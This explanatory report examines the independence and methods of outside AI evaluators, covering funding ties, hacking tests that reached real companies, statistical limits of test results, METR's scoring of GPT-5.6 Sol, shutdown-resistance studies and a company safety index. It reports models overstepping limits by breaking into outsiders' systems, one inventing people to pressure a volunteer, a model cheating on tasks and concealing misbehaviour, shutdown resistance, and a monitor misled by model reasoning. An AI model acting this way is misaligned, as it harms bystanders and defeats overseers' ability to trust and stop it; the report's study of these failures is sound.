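The experiment is also a warning about current proposals for government-approved evaluators. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue have an incentive to start "rubber-stamping stuff", and he wants governments to license them. But Gujarat's auditors already had official approval when they were hiding most violations in false reports. A licence would help much less if the developer could still choose and pay the evaluator.

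### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Funding can also undermine trust in a test even when nobody has falsified its results. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems had to stay secret because a model trained on the answers could score highly without being good at mathematics.

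The first versions of the accompanying paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the project. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated the paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

In January 2025 a contributor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors told her they had not known OpenAI would have access to the problems when others would not. Most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

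Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologised and said that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

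Besiroglu pointed to a set of problems OpenAI had not seen that Epoch could use to verify results. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then said this set was still in development. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

Epoch afterwards published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and it withheld the solutions to part of the set. When it released a harder tier of problems in July 2025, it disclosed from the start that OpenAI had commissioned them, and again withheld some. It also ran its own test of o3 in April 2025, after the model's public release, and reported a score of about 10%. Epoch was thus willing to publish a number that made its funder's headline result look less impressive. The score didn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the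 model, with more computing power and on an older set of problems.

The damage came from a contract that kept the funder's identity secret and an agreement on training that outsiders could not check. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch could have avoided most of the damage by insisting, before it took the money, on written terms that let it tell every contributor who was paying and withhold a set of problems from OpenAI from the start. If OpenAI had refused, Epoch would have had to decide whether the benchmark was worth building on OpenAI's terms, and the mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute.

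### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The broadest criticism of evaluators' independence covers their whole network rather than any one contract. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter demands that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". He argues that many of these members share staff and funders with each other and with the industry. He says much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

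Bak-Coleman's two main examples are Rajiv Dattani and Page Hedley. Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Hedley, who leads the forum member Guidelight, had earlier worked at OpenAI, at a university centre funded by effective altruists and at Longview Philanthropy, which pools donors' money. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three.

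METR's list of supporters confirms part of this. It includes Longview, Schmidt Sciences and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. METR bans donations from employees of frontier companies, but the ban doesn't mention investors in those companies. METR can therefore truthfully say it takes no money from AI companies, even though some of its funding comes from people who have profited from one.

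Other parts of the criticism go too far. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center in 2022 and names the Audacious Project grant, announced two years later, as its first funding on an institutional scale, so charities did not simply "spool up" the group, in Bak-Coleman's phrase. Its supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's institute, which hardly form a single bloc, though METR's page doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor dominates. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy & Technology as an exception among the members, and says that his map of the connections is incomplete and that he relied heavily on AI to make it.

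Hedley's career gives little reason to think he is loyal to OpenAI. In 2025 he helped organise an open letter that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring. Bak-Coleman would probably reply that individual intentions are irrelevant, since he is writing about structure and whether the public can trust it. He cites METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, in which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. That test is fair, and some reasonable outsiders would trust the assessment materially less.

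The likely direction of bias is less clear. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring findings about the company, but the same donor may fund evaluators because he fears an AI catastrophe, and so expect alarming findings. More likely, groups that share donors and friends will ask similar questions and overlook similar things. Another evaluator from the same network would then provide less of a check than it appears to.

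The main defence of evaluators' ties to developers is that expertise is scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right knowledge will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If evaluators excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, they would lose many of the people who know where to look for problems. They can instead disclose ties, keep a researcher away from her former team, and have someone without such ties review the conclusions.

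This defence works well for technical staff but much less well for funders and boards. A board member needs judgement and independence more than experience of training models, so an evaluator could recruit an unconnected chair even if it can't find unconnected engineers. A foundation that had never funded AI work could still pay for an evaluation. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can evaluate AI too.

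Disclosure also has limits. METR tells readers that some of its staff have close relationships with company employees, which is more than most groups disclose. But readers can't tell from this statement who those staff are or which paragraphs they might have softened. A public register of interests would help readers identify the staff, but not any softened paragraphs.

### A test for readers

To judge a group's independence, a reader can ask which findings would make it lose money, access or friends, and whether it has ever published any of them. Those findings differ by group, because a result that would ruin one evaluator might help another raise funds.

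METR puts its access at risk when it criticises a developer, as it did in May 2026 when it faulted Anthropic's risk report. Its *Frontier Risk Report* also concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). That finding was serious, but it perhaps threatened METR's access less than it might seem, because it covered four rivals and none had much reason to feel singled out. METR may have taken a greater risk in August 2026 by disclosing that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, because developers trust it with unreleased models.

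Publishing results that make AI look less powerful is a better test of METR's independence than publishing alarming ones, which are unlikely to cost it money because many of its donors already worry about AI. It published one in July 2025, when it reported that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of the time than without them. The programmers had thought the tools made them faster.

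Friendships are the hardest of the three to check from outside. A reader can look for criticism of a company where the group's leaders used to work. For example, a METR researcher helped find new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But the reader won't know if someone left out a criticism to spare a friend.

Vals AI needs a different test. It ranks models, so some developer always does badly, and a low score for one of them proves little about Vals AI's independence. Stronger evidence would be an admission that hurt its own interests, such as that one of its tests had stopped measuring anything useful, or that a model from a company in its lead investor's portfolio had done well only because it had been trained on the questions. For Accenture, the equivalent would be a finding that made its consulting clients hesitate to buy Claude.

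## Testing without harming bystanders

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can harm outsiders. In a hacking test, the tester has a model try to break into a computer system, often with the developer's safety filters switched off, to learn what a criminal could do with the model. If the system turns out to belong to an outsider, the tester has caused the kind of harm it was hired to measure. Incidents like this in tests for four leading developers came to light in 2026, and a government institute had a similar failure.

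### Real companies in a simulated network

Irregular, the security company that measured GPT-5's hacking skills, builds imitation company networks for models to attack. In a typical exercise, the model has to "capture the flag", or find a piece of secret information on another machine. Testing a model before release takes at least thousands of these simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular's post-mortem of 14 August 2026, *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

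In one exercise, the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and didn't notice that a little-known website already used it. This mistake would have been harmless in a sealed network, but the exercise had an internet connection that should have been closed. The instructions given to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models said they had no internet access. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, the model found the real website, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in.

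Nobody noticed the incidents for about half a year. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its past tests for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which had nothing to do with Irregular. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, had found three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the victims on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026).

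EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) gives Meta's later findings, and Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gives Google's statement.

| Developer | Affected tests | What happened to outsiders | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven runs, the earliest in January 2026 | Models broke into several organisations, copied user data and deleted records; a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems | 30 July; the January case in September |
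| OpenAI | Date not given | A model broke into a real website and used credentials it found there | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | A model accessed information on a website and changed its database | 5 August |
| Google | Three runs in May | Gemini gained access to systems at three companies | 18 September |

A tester can't list in advance everyone whom an open connection might expose to harm, as the software package shows. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published the package in a public library of code, where it stayed for about an hour. One of the systems that ran it belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for danger. Mythos 5 had no prior information about the company, but it collected the company's credentials and used them to get into a database.

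### One issue or several

Irregular maintains that all the public disclosures concern "the same underlying issue", which came from a single evaluation scenario. This fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's, but not the rest of Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario and only one involved a shared name. Several scenarios probably had the same fault, an open connection. If so, Irregular had to check everything built on the same setup, not just retire one scenario. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly places the problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than in four separate models.

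Irregular also gave no total. It wrote that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but did not say how many simulations it had run. At that rate, there could have been up to nine incidents in 100,000 simulations or up to 99 in a million.

On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson had declined to say whether other clients were affected. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Irregular had told Google about its three cases at the end of July. If so, Irregular already knew of a fourth client when Martin asked. In The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google says it detected the incidents in July but doesn't mention Irregular's warning. A week after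 Martin's article, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post-mortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google confirmed its part five weeks later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

A tester owes its clients confidentiality, and a client may need time to establish the facts, but Irregular could have published the number of affected clients and runs without naming anyone.

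At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that his company had made the "very straightforward" fix "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day of discovery, since the known incidents stretch from January to July.

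### Whose failures they were

Irregular left the connection open, missed the real website and didn't notice what the models were doing. It argues that monitoring is hard because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design, and ordinary security software flags nearly all of it. This is true of the attacks themselves, but much less true of internet traffic from a network that should have none, where any connection is a warning. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that experts interviewed by CNBC thought monitoring could have caught the open connection in time.

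The developers also had failures of their own. Anthropic's prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Developers may also be partly to blame for the time pressure, since a deadline of two or three days presumably reflects a planned release.

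Meta publicly attributed its case to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement carried by Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*. The statement did not satisfy US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Meta's chief executive that such errors with testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. She asked what standards Meta set for isolation, whether its staff had watched the tests, and how it notified victims. She seems right to question Meta, because it supplied the model and agreed to run it without safeguards.

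The models' share of the blame is harder to judge, and Anthropic changed its mind about it. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. In September it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now faulted them for tending to explain away evidence that the internet was real and for being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

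Anthropic's researchers had restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them:

- Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible real-world harm when the evidence of a real network was clearer, but mostly carried on. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
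- An unreleased research model had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns it kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

The last result also weakens Google's defence. Google does not regard its incidents as a fault in Gemini because the model stopped in all three cases, and the company gave the same reason for not disclosing them earlier. The fact that Gemini stopped three times is encouraging but weak evidence, and by then it had already entered other people's systems.

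A model's faults do not make anyone else less responsible. A model can't pay for a damaged database, and testers run hacking tests because they don't yet know how a new model will behave.

### How often to expect a break-in

Anthropic first found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in during 1,000 runs would be

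1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%,

and during 100,000 runs it would be about 99%. A risk that looks negligible for one run is therefore close to a certainty for a busy testing company.

The runs were not independent, however. Four of the six came from one scenario and hit the same target, because they shared a name and an open connection. To see why this matters, suppose a tester has 100 scenarios, and one has a fault that leads to a break-in in 4 of every 1,000 runs. The average across all scenarios is 4 in 100,000, close to Anthropic's rate. If she spreads 1,000 runs evenly across the scenarios, the chance of at least one break-in is about 4%. If she runs a single scenario 1,000 times, the chance is about 98% if it is the faulty one and zero otherwise.

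A tester has to inspect each scenario, because she can learn almost nothing about a faulty one from thousands of clean runs in others. If one run goes wrong, she should immediately stop every run of that scenario for every client. Irregular's clients shared this risk, since a scenario that was faulty for Anthropic could be faulty for its competitors too.

Anthropic's first count was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. That makes seven known runs, but the seventh was not among the 141,006, so changing the six to a seven would not give a better rate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Most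 of those transcripts did not come from hacking tests, so the search is of little use for estimating the risk per test.

### The AI Security Institute's open connection

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, describes a similar failure in its own testing. From 25 July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of these tests, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

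Here the institute left the connection open on purpose so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer, a bystander to the test, refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

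Mythos 5 caused known incidents in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

About 8% of the institute's runs went wrong, against 0.004% of those in Anthropic's first review, but these rates are not a fair comparison of how careful the two organizations were. The institute counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The institute had also opened the connection for every run, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look as if the task could not be solved by permitted means.

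The institute and Irregular made some of the same mistakes. Neither had live monitoring that could stop a run, and the models in both sets of tests lacked clear instructions about the internet. The institute handled the aftermath better. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour. A week later it published how many runs and actions were involved and which models were responsible.

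### What to settle before the first run

Both cases point to six precautions, and so far only some testers have taken any of them.

| Precaution | What went wrong without it | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation from outside | Nobody noticed Irregular's open connection for about half a year | Anthropic requires a check before every evaluation, from itself and from outside testers of its less restricted unreleased models |
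| Avoid real names for fictional targets | Models attacked a real website | Irregular says names need a fresh check before each run |
| Set stop rules | Anthropic's affected runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours | Anthropic, on the same terms; AISI is introducing live monitoring |
| Record each configuration | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Irregular plans a clearer process |
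| Fix who notifies victims | Each company improvised | No published rule; OpenAI said in August that it would review this |
| Agree on liability | Nobody has said publicly who would pay | No published agreement |

A tester can check that a network is isolated by trying to contact her own machine on the internet from inside it, and checking from outside whether anything arrives. This is better than reading the settings, which may be wrong. Ideally the developer repeats the test. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision. That is sensible, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack got out of a network that really was sealed.

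Domain names are easier to make safe, because internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test", that nobody can register. A model may recognise these as artificial and behave differently, so a tester who needs realism could buy the domain she wants to use. Either option is safer than just checking that no company already uses a name, since someone may register it the following week.

Stop rules belong in both the prompt and the monitoring. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies when the environment is faulty. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, since models often look for forbidden routes when no permitted one exists. The monitor should end a run at the first connection outside the agreed scope, whatever reason the model gives. Anthropic tried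 a monitor that read models' reasoning after the fact, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the network was simulated.

Lahav and the institute both argue that a realistic test of hacking skill sometimes still requires internet access, and a test without it could make a model look less dangerous than it is. The institute now has to justify each open connection and is building finer controls, which might, for example, let a model download only approved tools.

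A written record of the setup, signed by both sides, would have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular before any model started work. It would also help a tester later find every run that shared the fault.

The agreement should set separate rules for notifying victims and the public. The tester should tell victims immediately, without needing a client's permission, because they may have to change passwords and warn customers. The tester can delay publication to establish the facts, but only until a fixed date. The tester should also tell the model's developer early. The institute found its problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August.

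Liability may matter most to small groups. A contract can divide the cost between tester and developer, but it can't stop a victim from suing either of them. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether victims were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch, and none of them answered. Irregular's business seems not to have suffered. One of its founders said in September that it had lost no clients and that those relationships had grown stronger, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. But a nonprofit with a few staff and no insurance might not survive one lawsuit. Before it runs a hacking test, it should get the developer's written promise to cover claims by outsiders, or leave the test to someone else.

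## Drawing conclusions the evidence supports

After a test has run safely, the group still has to interpret the result. It can give false assurance, or it can raise a false alarm by warning of danger that the evidence does not support.

Outside groups are tempted both to overstate risks and to understate them. A frightening result brings press coverage and often donors, whereas almost nobody reports that a new model is about as risky as the last one. But a developer has little reason to invite back a tester who frightened its customers. A campaign group with no access to lose is therefore more likely to raise false alarms. An invited evaluator is more likely to give false assurance, and a group that needs both donors and access could make either mistake.

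With a fixed number of runs, a tester who waits for more failures before raising the alarm will raise fewer false alarms but miss more bad models. Suppose she would accept a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs but not one that misbehaves once in 100, and she has time for 300 runs. If she raises the alarm after a single failure, she will catch the worse model about 95% of the time but raise a false alarm about the better one 26% of the time. If she waits for three failures, she will almost never raise a false alarm, but she will miss the worse model 42% of the time. She needs more runs to reduce both errors. With 3,000 runs and an alarm at ten failures, she would hardly ever make either one.

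### From a score to a claim about risk

A result applies first to the system the tester had. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published on 26 June 2026, METR (2026) used an API to test the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safety restrictions. Anyone applying the results to a chatbot with filters in front of the model, or to an agent with different tools, has to allow for those differences.

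A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out, a process evaluators call "elicitation". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions in a biology test. This lowered its score, but it may have known the answers. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts such refusals as successes. The rule reduces the risk of wrongly judging a model safe but may overstate what a cautious model knows.

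Hard elicitation can instead make misbehavior look more common than it is. If a tester tries 500 prompts and one works, she has shown that the model can misbehave, but not that ordinary users will often see it do so. Readers can't judge how easily the misbehavior occurs unless she publishes how many prompts she tried.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Such a model may behave better in a test than in real use, or worse if it believes the harm is imaginary, as some models did in the hacking tests that reached real companies. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

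The last step, from a valid score to a statement about risk, depends on what the test left out. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on three hacking tests. OpenAI pointed out that its simulated networks lacked the defences and clutter of real ones, and that excellent results on all three tests would not prove the model could carry out severe attacks. It still treated the model as "High" risk because it could not rule out that ability, which is a good way to act on incomplete evidence. An outsider would raise a false alarm by announcing, from the same scores, that the model could take down a bank, and would give false assurance by calling it safe because nobody had proved the danger.

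### What 300 clean runs allow

Many evaluators would like to report that a model never misbehaved. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that 300 runs in a row are clean is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

If a tester runs a system 300 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 10,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of runs without a failure to get the upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but showing that failures happen less than once in a million uses would take about three million runs without a failure.

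Real tests often support weaker conclusions than the rule suggests. Three hundred runs of one scenario mostly measure how the model behaves in that scenario. If the model recognises the test in 80% of runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 60 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit on its failure rate rises to about 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million. An evaluator rarely knows how often the model recognised the test, so she should present the 1% as a limit for the conditions she tested, not for the product in general.

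### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main result for most models is a "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and estimates how long a task has to be before the model fails half the time. A horizon of ten hours means the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not mean the model can work for ten hours without stopping.

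GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
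|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The model can do about a day and a half of a programmer's work by the first figure and nearly seven weeks by the last. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure puts it roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A journalist could therefore have quoted METR accurately while reporting either that OpenAI's new model was unimpressive or that it was far ahead of everything else.

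None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

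METR wrote that it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It could have published only the 11.3 hours its usual method produced, and few readers would have questioned it. Publishing all three was much more honest, though it made the result harder to quote.

METR did reach a conclusion about risk, judging that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores OpenAI had shared, because its own measurement had largely failed. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider's name on it makes it look more independent than it is. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post. METR said it had changed no conclusions after this review and warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

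Another of METR's inferences is more debatable. The model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had found and shared incidents in which the model concealed what it had done. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Each point is reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what evidence from monitoring would count as bad news. A developer could get better evidence by planting examples of serious misbehaviour and measuring how many its monitors catch.

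### Whether models resisted being shut down

People can disagree over how to word a result as well as how to score it, and the wording can change what readers think happened. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a California nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to the public and policymakers, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism "to prevent itself from being turned off". The model did this in 7 of 100 runs when it was instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction.

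Seven cases are enough to show that the behaviour occurs, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The words "to prevent itself from being turned off" go beyond this evidence because they can easily suggest that the model wanted to survive. The model had interfered with its test environment and left itself unchanged, but a later *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control", went further and claimed that it had rewritten its own code to avoid being shut down.

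*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, offers conflicting instructions as a less dramatic explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown. The models had been told to finish a series of tasks and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the two researchers rewrote the instructions so that allowing the shutdown clearly took priority, the resistance disappeared in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers work for a company whose model Palisade had tested, which gives them an interest in the answer, but anyone with access to the models could repeat the comparison.

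Palisade replied with a much larger set of tests. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, reported more than 100,000 runs with 13 models. Clearer instructions generally reduced the resistance, but some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, in one case in 97% of runs. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers set rules that are supposed to carry more weight. Palisade argued that ambiguous instructions could not fully explain the resistance, but conceded that it had no robust explanation of its own.

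Both sides were partly right. The criticism showed that much of the original effect came from unclear priorities, so the first results were poor evidence of a wish to survive. The later tests showed that some models ignore a shutdown instruction even when it is fairly clear. This is a fault whatever the cause, because an operator needs the off switch to work even if she has worded her instructions badly. The fix still depends on the cause. If a model resists because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks above all else, developers should change those rewards, and they would learn little from looking for a survival instinct.

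In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticized this kind of research more broadly. They compared studies of scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers had excitedly reported that apes seemed to form sentences. Herbert Terrace had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to find out whether this was possible. When he studied video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

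The paper sees similar weaknesses in work on scheming:

- Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes.
- Many studies have no clear hypothesis and no control condition, a comparison run in which the supposed cause is missing.
- The theory of what scheming is, and why a model would do it, is often weak.
- Researchers describe results in words such as "pretends" or "wants" that assume a humanlike mind.

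The second of these fits the shutdown dispute especially well. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearer instructions were in effect a control condition, and Palisade could have included one from the start.

The criticism of anecdotes needs a qualification, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that a model can do something. That may be all a developer needs to know before it fixes a safeguard, though one case can't show how often the behaviour happens or why. The evidence has also improved since the paper appeared. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and OpenAI had found incidents by monitoring its own use of the model. Such incidents are harder to dismiss than a scenario a researcher invented. Even so, METR's definition of cheating is a good example of following the paper's advice, because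 a reader can check whether a model exploited a bug without judging its intentions.

### Grading companies

A scorecard instead makes a claim about how a company behaves, and combines many judgements into a single grade. The latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The domains include current harms, governance, and "existential safety", which is largely about whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute gathered public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey to fill gaps. Seven named experts then graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

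Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades are a little harsher than the points. On the scale in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, a B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, but Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI a C, so the institute evidently rounds down. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B- and eWeek's headline would not have been true.

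Weights matter more than rounding. Suppose a scorecard rates two firms on three items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Equal weights | Item 1 counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Firm B | 50 | 70 | 65 | 61.7 | 58.8 |

Firm B leads if all three items count equally, but firm A leads if the first counts for half and the others for a quarter each. The ranking changes once the first item counts for more than about 37%, barely above its equal share of 33%. The scores alone don't show which firm is safer, because the answer depends on what the reader thinks is important. A scorecard maker can recalculate the ranking under several sets of weights and publish which positions change.

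Anthropic would probably still rank first in the index after such a check. It led five of the six domains, and in the sixth, risk assessment, no company scored above a C+. OpenAI could rank first only if risk assessment received almost all the weight. Lower rankings may be less secure.

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. This protects experts from pressure, but it hides disagreement, since an A and an F average to a C just as two Cs do. It also makes conflicts of interest harder to check. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed. OpenAI placed second, which doesn't suggest that she graded it unfairly, but outsiders can't verify this. The institute could publish the spread of grades for each company without naming the experts.

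Companies can answer the survey and also dispute the result. After an earlier edition in July 2025, Google DeepMind said that its approach to safety went well beyond what the index captured. That may be true of any company that does more than it publishes, although the survey is meant to let companies report such work. An index based mainly on documents can also rate a company too highly. The July 2026 edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad set of tests. Days after the edition was published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of those tests. The cutoff for evidence was five weeks before the attack, so the experts could not have taken it into account. But the ranking could not support the conclusion that OpenAI tested safely.

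Some reports about the index have made similar mistakes that exaggerate the danger. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* described an earlier edition as an audit that found leading AI tools failing global safety benchmarks, but the experts had mainly graded companies' practices. eWeek was more careful and told readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

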